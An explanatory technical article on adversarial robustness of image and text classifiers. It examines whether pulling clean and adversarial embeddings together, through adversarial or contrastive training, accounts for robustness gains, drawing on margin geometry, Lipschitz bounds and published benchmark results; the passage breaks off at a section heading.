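# Embedding-space geometry of clean and adversarial examples, and whether pulling them together explains robustness gains

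## Embeddings, adversarial examples and hard positives

A neural network that classifies images or text can classify an input correctly but misclassify an altered copy that a person could barely tell apart from it. The altered copy is called an adversarial example, and a network is robust to the extent that such copies don't change its answers. Before giving an answer, the network computes a long list of numbers for each input, and we can measure the distance between the lists for the original and the altered copy. Some studies find that training that brings the two lists closer together also makes a network more robust, and they attribute the added robustness to the closeness. Explaining how to test this causal claim requires a few more terms.

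### Encoder, head and embedding

A classifier consists of an encoder and a head. The encoder, which holds nearly all of the layers, turns an input into a vector called its embedding, or representation. The head turns the embedding into one score per class (a logit), and the class with the highest score is the predicted label. Meng, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks*, write the split as h = f(X) and ŷ = c(h). Their encoder f is the language model BERT, and their head c is a small network on top of it. Image classifiers usually have a simpler head with one weight vector per class, and each logit is the inner product of that class's weight vector with the embedding. Every layer produces a vector, but "embedding" here usually means the last one before the head.

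Distance between embeddings is used to measure similarity for two reasons. First, the head receives only the embedding, so two inputs with the same embedding must get the same label, and two inputs with nearly the same embedding get nearly the same scores if the head is reasonably smooth. Second, a network that learns to separate classes, such as cats and trucks, tends to gather each class in its own region. Contrastive training, described below, makes closeness an explicit goal. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) describes the goal as an encoder that places semantically similar samples close together and dissimilar ones farther apart.

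Distances between embeddings are meaningful only relative to the embeddings' overall scale. Multiplying every embedding by ten and dividing a linear head's weights by ten makes every distance ten times larger without changing any predicted label.

### What counts as a small change

Before we can count errors on "barely different" inputs, we need a threat model, which defines the set of altered inputs that the attacker may use. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) take a clean example x that the classifier labels correctly and allow any valid input z within a distance ε of x. If the classifier gives z a different label, z is an adversarial example.

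For images, the distance is usually the largest change to any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm). On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual limit is 8/255. Colour values run from 0 to 255, and the attacker may change all 3,072 values in an image at once, raising or lowering each by up to 8.

Words are discrete, so text can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, and the usual attack replaces words with synonyms. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) lists each word's nearest neighbours in a table of word vectors and lets the attacker swap any word in the sentence for one on its list. These vectors represent individual dictionary entries, whereas the embeddings that matter here represent whole sentences. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack that also requires the whole sentence's similarity to the original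 to stay above a threshold. A separate neural network computes that similarity, so the limit on the attack is itself measured in another network's embedding space.

These rules preserve meaning only roughly. When Jin and colleagues asked people to label original and altered texts without knowing which was which, the labels agreed for 92% of movie reviews and 85% of sentence pairs from an inference task. Some of the disagreement is probably labeling noise, but some must come from sentences whose meaning changed, and a model that changes its answer on those isn't making a mistake.

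### How attacks search, and how to score them

An attacker who holds a network's weights can compute, for every pixel value, whether raising it or lowering it would increase the loss, which is the penalty that training drives down. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every value by the full ε in the harmful direction, once. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

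x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x(t), y)) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, y for the true label and α for the step size, while Π moves any value outside the allowed region back to its edge. Despite the word "descent" in its name, the attack increases the loss. Even the one-step version, FGSM, can sharply reduce an ordinary network's accuracy. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports that a classifier of handwritten digits fell from 99.2% accuracy to 6.4% under FGSM, with a limit of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

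TextFooler works without gradients. It ranks words by how much the model's score for the current label falls when each one is deleted. In that order, it tries up to 50 close synonyms for each word, discarding any that have the wrong part of speech or make the sentence too different from the original, until the label changes. On short movie reviews, this cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% while replacing about one word in six. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but picked them at random, accuracy was still 68.3%. Most of the drop therefore comes from choosing which words to replace, so random rewording is a poor substitute for an attack.

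Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack, and it can vary widely with the attack. Mądry and colleagues reported that one CIFAR-10 network, trained for robustness, had 87.3% accuracy on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that an attack that fails may have missed a better perturbation. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value. Only a certificate, meaning a proof that no allowed change alters the label, rules out a missed perturbation.

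How loose can the bound be? Croce and Hein traced two ways in which PGD overstates robustness. Its fixed step size often suits the problem badly. And the usual loss goes flat when a network is very confident: multiplying all logits by a large constant changes no label, yet it can leave the gradient at zero for almost every pixel, and PGD then has nothing to follow. Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with no settings to tune:

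- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size
- a second such version, which aims at particular wrong classes and uses a loss that ignores the scale of the logits
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and only queries the model

AutoAttack runs four attacks on each input and counts the input as robust if all four fail. On more than 50 published models, it almost always gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 of them the accuracy was more than 10% lower.

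AutoAttack has since become the common test of robustness. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected AutoAttack results for the 98 robust CIFAR-10 models that the RobustBench leaderboard lists at the 8/255 limit. Their average accuracy is 87.49% on clean images and 53.44% under attack. The most robust model reaches 93.6% and 75.28%, well above the figures from 2017 and against a stronger test, though it still misclassifies about one image in four under attack.

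Studies of text more often report the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the attack succeeds, but they differ in which inputs they count. For example, BERT's accuracy on movie reviews fell from 86.0% to 11.5% under attack. The attack turned a right answer into a wrong one on 74.5% of all test inputs, which is 86.6% of the inputs that BERT had classified correctly. Jin and colleagues divide wrong predictions by the number of adversarial examples, which gives 88.5% if every test input contributes one. Meng and colleagues define the rate over all test examples when they describe their method, but over correctly classified ones in their experiments, so that differences in clean accuracy do not confound the comparison. When the rate is calculated over correctly classified inputs, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy times one minus the success rate.

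### Adversarial training

The most widely used defence puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where S is the set of allowed perturbations and E is the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: find the change δ that hurts the current network most. The outer minimum is the trainer's: choose weights that keep the loss low even then. In practice each round of training runs a few steps of PGD on a batch of images and updates the weights on the perturbed copies. The copies go stale as soon as the weights change, so the next round makes new ones.

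This requires more computation and usually lowers clean accuracy somewhat. Bunzel reports that clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is on average 7.59 points lower than for ordinary networks with the same or a closely related architecture. For text, computation is the larger obstacle because, as Bouri and colleagues note, each adversarial sentence requires a complex search through discrete words.

The formula rewards correct labels on perturbed inputs and has no term for embeddings. If clean and adversarial embeddings end up closer together, that is a by-product.

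### Contrastive training and hard positives

Contrastive training works on embeddings directly and needs no labels. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020) introduced a version that makes two altered views of each image by random cropping, colour shifts and blur. The two views of one image form a positive pair, and every other view in the batch serves as a negative. A batch of four images thus yields eight views, each with one positive and six negatives. Training raises the similarity of the positive pair relative to the negatives. *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (2019) draws its negatives from a queue of recently encoded examples, and Meng and colleagues built their BERT method on that design.

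A hard positive is an altered copy of a text that should keep its meaning but that the encoder places far from the original. Random alterations tend to produce easy positives, which a half-trained encoder already places near the original. Meng and colleagues generate hard positives with their own attack, which swaps words one at a time, choosing each swap to raise the contrastive loss as much as possible. They then train the encoder on these altered copies.

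A hard positive is easy to confuse with a test-time adversarial example, since both are sentences with a few synonyms swapped in. Jin and colleagues made a test-time adversarial example from this line in a movie review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." TextFooler replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", and a trained sentiment classifier changed its label. TextFooler stopped searching once the label was wrong, and the altered sentence was used to test the classifier.

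Now suppose that an encoder is still in contrastive training, without sentiment labels. An attack might turn the same line into one about "artificial scenes" because that swap moves the embedding farthest from the original's. The next update pulls the two embeddings together. The altered line is a hard positive. The procedure doesn't test whether a classifier later built on the encoder would mislabel it.

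So one review can have three points in embedding space: the clean example, its hard positive and its adversarial example. Contrastive training acts on the gap between the clean example and the hard positive. Robustness depends on where the adversarial example lands, and Meng and colleagues state that this point plays no part in their contrastive training. (Adversarial training does use adversarial examples, but ones made against the network as it stood at that moment. The test uses new ones.)

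### The closeness explanation

Call the vector from a clean example's embedding to that of its perturbed copy the displacement, and its length the clean-adversarial distance. After measuring such distances in BERT, Meng and colleagues concluded that their method "improves model robustness by pulling clean examples and adversarial examples closer". Spelled out, the explanation is a chain of three links:

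1. Training shortens the displacement between clean examples and their adversarial examples.
2. A shorter displacement prevents boundary crossings, meaning that the adversarial embedding stays in the region where the head gives the correct label.
3. Those prevented crossings are the robustness gain.

Each link can fail separately. Training may bring hard positives close to clean examples while an attacker finds other word swaps that still move the embedding a long way. Closeness among clean embeddings doesn't show robustness either. *CÆNL* (2026) cites work on networks whose clean embeddings form a neat, compact arrangement by class, which small adversarial perturbations can disrupt if the network is not robust.

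Even a small shift in an embedding can cross a nearby decision boundary, and how much the shift matters depends on the classification head. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) compares the usual inner-product head with one that picks the class whose centre is nearest to the embedding, and argues that the same shift usually changes the inner-product scores by a larger proportion. In a CIFAR-10 test without adversarial training, the accuracy of the network with the inner-product head collapsed under a very small perturbation, while the network with the distance head stayed accurate. The test used a single gradient attack, so part of the difference may be due to the attack failing against an unfamiliar head, though the argument about proportions does not depend on this test.

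Clean and adversarial embeddings may move closer together, and this may prevent some label changes, while most of the robustness gain comes from something else. Contrastive training also pushes unmatched inputs apart, which could leave more room between classes. An attack would then have to move an embedding farther to change its label, so the network would make fewer errors under attack even if clean and adversarial embeddings stayed as far apart as before.

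## How an attack moves an embedding across a decision boundary

An attack changes the predicted label in two steps. The change to the input, δ, moves the embedding from its clean position h to h + d, and the displacement d then changes the scores. The second step, from displacement to label, is the easiest place to start because most heads are linear, and simple geometry gives exact answers for linear heads.

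### From displacement to label

A linear head gives class k the score s_k = w_k · h + b_k, where w_k is the weight vector for that class and b_k is a constant. Suppose class i has the highest score. Its lead over class j is

s_i − s_j = (w_i − w_j) · h + (b_i − b_j)

and the boundary between the two classes is the set of embeddings for which this lead is zero. That set is flat (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) and perpendicular to the vector w_i − w_j. The shortest route to it runs straight against w_i − w_j. Each unit of movement along that route reduces the lead by ‖w_i − w_j‖, the length of the weight difference, so the lead runs out after a distance of

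(s_i − s_j) / ‖w_i − w_j‖

*Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) uses this formula for the distance from an embedding to a boundary. It divides the lead by the length of the weight difference because doubling all the weights and constants in the head doubles every lead but leaves the boundaries where they were. As a result, the nearest boundary may not be the one with the runner-up. If the runner-up trails by 1 and the weight difference has length 2, its boundary is 0.5 away, while the boundary with a class that trails by 1.5 is only 0.3 away if the length is 5. We call the smallest of these distances r.

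After a displacement d, the lead over class j is (s_i − s_j) + (w_i − w_j) · d. The inner product of two vectors can't fall below minus the product of their lengths, so the new lead is at least

(s_i − s_j) − ‖w_i − w_j‖ ‖d‖

and this is positive whenever ‖d‖ is smaller than the distance to that boundary. If ‖d‖ < r, it is positive for every rival class at once, and the label cannot change. The second link of the closeness explanation, from shorter displacements to fewer crossings, rests on this no-flip guarantee.

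The bound can also be stated for logits, without the head's weights. Kalita and Singh (2026) prove in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* that a label can change only if the logit margin is at most √2 times the length of the change in the logits. The factor √2 comes from the worst case, in which the change lowers the top logit and raises another logit by the same amount.

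### A worked example

In a simple example, embeddings have two coordinates and there are two classes, cat and truck. The weight vectors are (1, 0) for cat and (−1, 0) for truck, with no constants. The cat score is the first coordinate, the truck score is its negative, and the boundary is the vertical line where the first coordinate is zero. The weight difference is (2, 0), with length 2. A cat photograph with the embedding (0.5, 1) scores 0.5 for cat and −0.5 for truck, so its lead is 1 and its distance to the boundary is 1/2 = 0.5. The last row of the table adds a second cat photograph, which starts much farther from the boundary.

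| Clean embedding | Distance to boundary | Displacement | Length | New scores (cat, truck) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | (0, 3) | 3 | 0.5, −0.5 | cat |
| (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | (−0.6, 0) | 0.6 | −0.1, 0.1 | truck |
| (4, 1) | 4 | (−3, 0) | 3 | 1, −1 | cat |

The displacement of 3 in the first row runs parallel to the boundary and changes neither score. The displacement of 0.6 is a fifth as long, but it causes an error because it points straight at the boundary, which is only 0.5 away, and crosses it. The second photograph's embedding can move 3 units straight towards the boundary and the photograph will still get the right label.

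Whether the label changes therefore depends on the distance to the boundary as well as the length of the displacement. If training halves every displacement, the 0.6 becomes 0.3, which is less than the 0.5 needed to reach the boundary, and the error disappears. Had the displacement been 1.2, halving it would have left 0.6, and the photograph would still have been classified as a truck. Training could also prevent the error by moving the clean embedding from 0.5 to 0.7 away from the boundary, with the displacement still at 0.6.

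Real embeddings can move in many more directions without affecting the classification. In ResNet-18, a common image network, the embedding has 512 coordinates. With ten classes, the differences between weight vectors span at most nine dimensions, so movement in the remaining 503 doesn't change any class's lead over another. The ordinary distance between a clean and an adversarial embedding counts movement in all 512 dimensions equally.

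### From input change to displacement

The encoder is deep and nonlinear, so no simple formula gives the displacement that a given change of input will cause. There is an upper bound, though. An encoder has Lipschitz constant K if its output never moves more than K times as far as its input:

‖d‖ ≤ K ‖δ‖

Together with the no-flip guarantee, this means no input change shorter than r/K can alter the label. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) states essentially this result. On CIFAR-10, the usual limit of 8/255 on each of 3,072 values allows changes of Euclidean length up to about 1.74, so the bound protects an image only if its embedding lies at least 1.74 K from the nearest boundary.

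Few images in an ordinary network meet that condition, because the K that one can compute is far too large. The standard method bounds each layer separately and multiplies the results, as though every layer could stretch the same input by its maximum amount. Tsuzuku and colleagues measured how loose the guarantee was in a network without special regularisation. Their computed constant was about 39.9 times their estimate of the true one. Using the steepest slope anywhere instead of the slope near each image loosened the guarantee by a further factor of 1.13, and the remaining gap to the smallest adversarial change that an attack found was a factor of 1.82. Together, these factors make the guaranteed radius roughly one-eightieth of the change that fooled the network.

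Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* that numerical bounds for standard pretrained networks are still too loose to be useful, while networks built to have a small Lipschitz constant lose clean accuracy. They therefore estimate a Lipschitz constant near each input and reject inputs whose margin is so small that an attack could have produced them. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, their detectors rejected every successful attack in the test, but the formal certificate covered only 62–82% of them. With a Euclidean attack limit of 0.5, one detector also rejected 93.6% of clean images, and adversarial training of the classifier reduced this to 32.2%.

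Making K small is not a goal in itself either. Tsuzuku and colleagues train networks to keep their margins large relative to K, and note that if the demanded radius is extremely large, the best solution is a constant function. A constant encoder gives every clean input the same embedding as its adversarial copy, so no attack can change the prediction, but it also can't distinguish one class from another.

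The Lipschitz bound gives only the maximum effect of an input change, so the size of the change predicts its actual effect poorly. Kalita and Singh applied mild alterations to CIFAR-10 images and counted how often four networks changed their predictions. JPEG compression moved the images about half as far as a 10% increase in brightness (9.3 compared with 19.1 in Euclidean distance) but changed 21.7% of predictions, compared with 2.8% for brightness.

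### When the geometry explains an error

There is an exact condition for a changed label. An embedding with label i gets a different label when, for some class j,

(w_j − w_i) · d > s_i − s_j

In words, the part of the displacement that points towards class j has to use up the lead over class j. It is tempting to treat this as an explanation of adversarial errors. But moving the terms around turns the inequality into

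w_j · (h + d) + b_j > w_i · (h + d) + b_i

which says that class j outscores class i on the perturbed input. That is simply what a changed label means. A researcher who measures both sides on attacked inputs will find that the condition predicts every error, and the finding would be the same for any network, any attack and any training method.

Kalita and Singh make this point about their own √2 bound. They found that no image with a margin above the bound changed its label, but they say that when the displacement comes from the same pair of images, such a check "cannot validate the bound" and only tests whether the code works.

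A geometric explanation needs quantities that researchers can measure without knowing whether the attack succeeded, so that its predictions can be wrong. The distance to the boundary qualifies if it is measured from the clean input alone, and so does a displacement measured on other images or under another attack.

Kalita and Singh built a certificate along these lines. They applied six mild alterations, such as a 2° rotation and a slight blur, to 1,000 calibration images and recorded each image's largest logit displacement, multiplied by √2. For a guarantee at the 5% level, the threshold is a value that about 95% of those results do not exceed. A new image is certified, without being perturbed, if its clean logit margin is above the threshold. Across 84 runs, this certified 23.2% of images on average, and at most 0.3% of images in any run were certified and then changed label. Coverage ranged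 from 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to 63.5% for transformers on STL-10, another photograph collection, where the transformers' margins were large relative to their displacements. The guarantee assumes that new displacements resemble the calibration ones, which an attacker would try to prevent.

In the same experiments, the size of the displacement in the convolutional networks was almost uncorrelated with the margin (a rank correlation of −0.02), and the images whose labels changed were mostly those with small margins. Kalita and Singh conclude that the mild alterations move correctly and incorrectly classified images by similar amounts, and that the margin determines which of them change label. Because this compares images within a network under harmless alterations, it doesn't rule out that one training method makes a network more robust than another does by shortening displacements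 under attack. Anyone who makes that claim should report the margins too.

### Where attacks send the embedding

An ordinary attack only has to make the network misclassify an image. It increases the loss for the true class, which doesn't require the image's embedding to end up among those of another class. The embedding could land in empty space on the wrong side of a decision boundary.

*Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness* (Mao, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) plots the embeddings of CIFAR-10 images in two dimensions, before and after PGD attacks. In a network without defences, adversarial images of deer split into clusters according to the wrong class the network assigned them. Truck images that were misclassified as birds were in the middle of the bird cluster. Adversarial training weakened this pattern, but most of the trucks misclassified as birds were still inside the bird cluster.

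Two-dimensional plots of high-dimensional data can distort distances, so distances computed from the embeddings matter more. Mao and colleagues took the adversarial images that a network assigned to a wrong class and computed their average distance to the clean images of that class, using a measure that depends only on the angle between embeddings. They divided this by the average distance among those clean images. A ratio of 1 means that the adversarial images are, on average, no farther from the clean images of the class than those images are from each other. For an adversarially trained network, the ratio was 1.053 on CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit and 0.995 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

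Some of this closeness follows from the selection, since an image that the head classifies as a bird must lie on the bird side of the boundary. But it doesn't have to lie as close to the birds as they lie to one another, so that part of the result is informative. Mao and colleagues found similar evidence without using the head, by classifying each image by a vote among the 50 nearest embeddings. For the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the vote was correct for 87.06% of clean images and 47.46% of adversarial ones, so the attacks had moved many embeddings into the wrong neighbourhood as well as across the head's boundary.

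Their further claim, that stronger attacks push embeddings closer to the false class, has weaker support. Raising the limit from 8/255 to 25/255 lowered the ratio from 1.053 to 1.007 for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. But it raised the ratio from 1.038 to 1.210 for a network trained with logit pairing, which penalises differences between clean and adversarial logits, and from 1.093 to 1.390 for one trained with their own method.

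That method adds a penalty that pulls an adversarial embedding towards a clean image of its true class and pushes it away from the nearest image of another class. Against PGD with 20 random restarts, CIFAR-10 accuracy rose from 45.21% with plain adversarial training to 50.03%. Because the penalty both pulls and pushes, the gain could come from either effect.

In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found an even clearer version of this movement in networks trained for a very long time. Such networks show neural collapse, in which the training-set embeddings of each class gather tightly around the class average and the averages spread out symmetrically. With ten classes, the averages are about 96 degrees apart. PGD moved embeddings from the average of their true class to within a small angle of a wrong class's average.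 Random noise with a standard deviation equal to the attack's limit barely disturbed the clusters, so the direction of the input change must matter a great deal.

The displacement also grows from layer to layer. In the early layers, Su and colleagues could hardly distinguish clean from adversarial data, and a classifier that picked the nearest class average in those layers labelled about 40% of adversarial examples correctly, compared with 0% for the full network. After adversarial training, the class averages for clean and perturbed training images coincided in the last layer before the head, which fits the closeness explanation. But robustness doesn't require tight clusters, because TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predicted probabilities for clean and perturbed images, also produced robust networks, and their embeddings did not collapse in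 this way.

Some attacks move an embedding farther past the boundary than others. PGD keeps increasing the loss after the label has changed. When Kalita and Singh attacked 14 CIFAR-10 networks with PGD at a limit of 4/255, the attacked image had a higher top probability than the clean one in about 90% of random pairs. FAB searches for the smallest change that succeeds, so it stops at the boundary. Ngnawé and colleagues found that 99% of FAB's adversarial examples in an adversarially trained ResNet-18 had a logit margin of 0.06 or less, while the cutoff for calling an image vulnerable was 11.04.

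Zhang and colleagues argue that an adversarial example must stay close to the boundary, while Mao and colleagues found examples in the middle of the false class. Both can be true because "close" here means within K times the attack limit, and that distance reaches the middle of the false class when K is large enough.

### Margin consistency

The distance to the boundary in embedding space is easy to compute, but security depends on the input margin, which is the size of the smallest change to the input that alters the label. If inputs with large margins in one space also had large margins in the other, one could identify the inputs that are easy to attack with a single pass through the network.

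Ngnawé and colleagues call a model margin-consistent if its input-space and embedding-space margins rank all inputs in the same order. For the embedding-space margin, they use the logit margin, which is proportional to the distance r when all pairs of weight vectors are equally far apart. They got nearly the same results with the exact distance.

They prove that margin consistency is necessary and sufficient for using the logit margin to find vulnerable inputs. If a model is margin-consistent, then for every attack limit ε some cutoff on the logit margin perfectly separates the inputs that an attacker can flip within ε from the others. This cutoff is the logit margin of the flippable input with the largest input margin. Conversely, if the two margins rank some pair of inputs in opposite orders, no cutoff works when ε equals the smaller input margin of the pair. An attacker can then flip only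 one of the two inputs, and it has the larger logit margin, so any cutoff that flags it also wrongly flags the other.

No real network is perfectly consistent, so Ngnawé and colleagues tested how close 32 robust models come, 19 for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes). They estimated the input margin of each of the 10,000 test images by running FAB with no limit on the size of the change. These estimates are upper bounds because FAB may miss a smaller change, but the robust accuracies calculated from them differed from AutoAttack's by only about one percentage point on average. The input margin comes from an attack and the other margin from a pass over the clean image, so their agreement is not guaranteed in the way the exact condition is.

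Kendall's τ measures the agreement between two rankings, and is 1 if they agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. Without ties, a τ of 0.75 means that the rankings order 87.5% of all pairs of images the same way.

| Models | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| 17 of the 19 CIFAR-10 models | 0.68 to 0.82 |
| 13 CIFAR-100 models | 0.74 to 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10 model from Xu and colleagues (2023) | 0.43 |
| CIFAR-10 model from Ding and colleagues (2020) | 0.28 |

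The strength of the correlation did not depend on robust accuracy. The model with a τ of 0.43 had a robust accuracy of 63.89%, among the highest in the set, while an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with a τ of 0.75 reached only 36.91%. So a network can resist attacks well even though distances in its embedding space are a fairly weak guide to which images are safe. Both outliers came from methods that try to enlarge input margins directly during training, but with only two, this may be a coincidence.

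The outliers' embeddings still contained much of the information about input margins that the linear head's boundary distance did not reflect. When Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small additional nonlinear network to predict input margins from these embeddings, τ rose from 0.28 to 0.57 and from 0.43 to 0.62.

A Lipschitz bound does not guarantee margin consistency. If the logit margin is at most ten times the input margin, two images with input margins of 1 and 2 can still have logit margins of 8 and 3, which reverses their order. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that a stronger property explains the high correlations. Near each input, the encoder may act as a local isometry, meaning that it preserves distances up to a constant factor, at least in directions that lead straight to the boundary. The closest adversarial example in input space would then also map to the closest boundary point in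 embedding space. They show that the distance between the embeddings of an image and its closest adversarial example correlates with both the input margin and the logit margin. The hypothesis predicts both correlations, but they don't establish that the encoder preserves distances.

Extreme neural collapse could break the relationship, because if all images of a class had the same embedding, they would also have the same logit margin. The results also concern models trained for robustness. *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (2026), which applies the idea to microscope slides of lung cancer, repeats the warning that input margins mean little in a network without adversarial training, because nearly every image is easy to attack there.

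In the models Ngnawé and colleagues tested, images tend to be harder to attack when their closest adversarial examples have distant embeddings, which conflicts with a simple reading of the closeness explanation. FAB stops at the decision boundary, so the distance between the clean and adversarial embeddings indicates how far away the boundary is. With PGD at a fixed perturbation limit, a large distance may instead mean that the attack has moved the embedding deep into another class. A large distance can therefore indicate either more or less robustness, depending on the attack used.

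## How contrastive training pulls an input and its hard positive together

Contrastive training pulls inputs towards their positives, which can reduce the distance between clean and adversarial examples only indirectly. It also moves other inputs at the same time. The loss formula shows how strong each effect is.

### The loss and its gradient

Most contrastive methods use a loss known as InfoNCE. Let z be the vector for an input, z⁺ the vector for its positive, and z₁ to z_N the vectors for the negatives, all scaled to length 1. The loss for this input is

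ℓ = −log [ exp(z · z⁺ / τ) / ( exp(z · z⁺ / τ) + Σₖ exp(z · zₖ / τ) ) ]

where τ is a positive constant, the temperature. The fraction works like a predicted probability: it is the chance of picking the positive out of the N + 1 candidates when more similar candidates are likelier picks. Call it p⁺, and let pₖ be the corresponding probability for negative k, so that p⁺ and all the pₖ add up to 1. The loss is near zero when p⁺ is near 1.

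Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, differentiate the loss with respect to each similarity. The derivative is −(1 − p⁺)/τ for the positive and pₖ/τ for negative k. Each similarity is an inner product with z, so the chain rule gives the gradient on the embedding:

∇ℓ = (1/τ) [ Σₖ pₖ zₖ − (1 − p⁺) z⁺ ]

Training moves against the gradient, which reverses the signs. The z⁺ term pulls z towards the positive with strength (1 − p⁺)/τ, and each zₖ term pushes it away from a negative with strength pₖ/τ. Training changes the encoder's weights rather than z itself, so z follows this direction only roughly. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the pull is as strong as all the pushes combined, so InfoNCE can't bring a pair together without also pushing other inputs apart.

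The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their inner product, so raising the inner product shortens the distance. If the lengths aren't fixed, the inner product can also rise because the vectors grow longer.

The formula also shows why hard positives are useful. Suppose τ is 0.2 and there are only two negatives, with similarities of 0.6 and 0.4 to the input. An easy positive with a similarity of 0.9 gives a 1 − p⁺ of 0.23, while a hard positive with a similarity of 0.5 gives 0.69, so the hard positive is pulled toward the input about three times as strongly.

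The temperature determines how the push is divided among the negatives. In the same example, the nearer negative receives 73% of the push at a temperature of 0.2 and 95% at 0.07. Wang and Liu trained CIFAR-10 networks at these two temperatures and found that the lower one spread the embeddings more evenly, while the higher one left local clusters. A very low temperature is risky because the nearest negatives are often false negatives, which belong to the same class as the input. *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022) describes the same trade-off and proposes adapting the temperature during training.

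### Alignment and uniformity

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, measure the effects of the pull and the push separately. Alignment is the average distance between the embeddings of an input x and its positive x⁺, raised to some positive power α:

E ‖f(x) − f(x⁺)‖^α

Uniformity describes how evenly the embeddings cover the sphere of vectors with length 1. For two inputs x and y drawn independently from the data, and a positive constant t, the measure is

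log E exp( −t ‖f(x) − f(y)‖² )

Lower values are better for both measures, and only a perfectly even distribution minimises the second.

They prove that InfoNCE approaches a sum of two such terms as the number of negatives grows. After subtracting log N, which doesn't depend on the encoder, the limit is

−(1/τ) E[ f(x) · f(x⁺) ] + E_x[ log E_y exp( f(x) · f(y) / τ ) ]

The first term is smallest exactly when every input has the same embedding as its positive. The second is smallest when the embeddings are spread perfectly evenly, if an encoder can produce such a distribution. The second term is needed because an encoder that maps every input to the same point would also minimise the first.

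With a finite set of training images, no encoder can achieve both goals, because perfect alignment puts all the copies of an image at a single point, and a finite number of points can't cover a sphere evenly. Training therefore results in a compromise between the two.

An encoder can have good alignment without being robust, because alignment is an average over random copies of an image, while an attacker searches for the worst copy. *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Kim, Tack and Hwang, 2020) tested SimCLR, which pairs random crops and recolourings of the same image. With a linear head, a SimCLR encoder correctly classified 91.25% of clean CIFAR-10 images but only 0.63% under a PGD attack limited to 8/255.

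### How the push can make a network easier to attack

An ordinary supervised network also fails at that limit, so the result doesn't show that contrastive training is harmful. In *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*, Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of training under a much weaker attack. They trained a ResNet-50 for 1,000 epochs with each method and averaged five runs. One version, supervised contrastive training, uses labels to treat all images of a class as positives for one another. The last row of the table shows their remedy, described below.

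| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, ordinary classification loss | 95.4% | 18.6% |
| Supervised contrastive | 95.5% | 24.3% |
| Self-supervised contrastive (SimCLR) | 92.7% | 13.7% |
| SimCLR with suspected false negatives removed | 93.5% | 19.3% |

At 8/255, both the supervised and the self-supervised network scored 0%, so the difference in vulnerability shows up only for very small perturbations.

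Gupta and colleagues argue that false negatives make self-supervised contrastive networks easier to attack than supervised ones. Without labels, training pushes a photograph of a cat away from photographs of other cats as well as from those of trucks. Individual images then spread evenly over the sphere, classes take up wide regions with little space between them, and more images end up near a boundary. The average distance between images of different classes was 1.98 times the average distance within a class in the supervised contrastive network, but 1.19 times in the self-supervised one. The mathematical argument for this chain is heuristic, since it uses surface area on the sphere as a stand-in for distance.

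Networks trained without negatives provide a partial check on this explanation. Under AutoAttack at 0.25/255, an ImageNet network trained with one such method, BYOL, kept 17.34% accuracy, compared with 16.16% for a supervised network and 4.41% for SimCLR, which fits the explanation. A transformer trained with DINO, which also uses no negatives, did better than its supervised counterpart under the same attack (51.46% vs. 46.99%) but much worse under PGD at 1/255 (14.14% vs. 27.53%). These public pretrained networks differ in more than their use of negatives, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

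The remedy is better evidence because it changes only the suspected cause. During training, Gupta and colleagues drop from the negatives any image whose similarity to the input exceeds a threshold. The threshold starts at 0.99, when the encoder's similarities are still unreliable, and falls to 0.7. Accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 rose from 13.7% to 19.3%, closing just over half the gap to supervised contrastive training.

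This gain required no adversarial examples in training and no stronger pull between an image and its perturbed copies. The study didn't measure distances between clean and adversarial examples, so they may have shrunk anyway. But the result suggests that pushing embeddings apart can matter a good deal, and can do harm when it separates members of the same class.

### Hard positives for BERT
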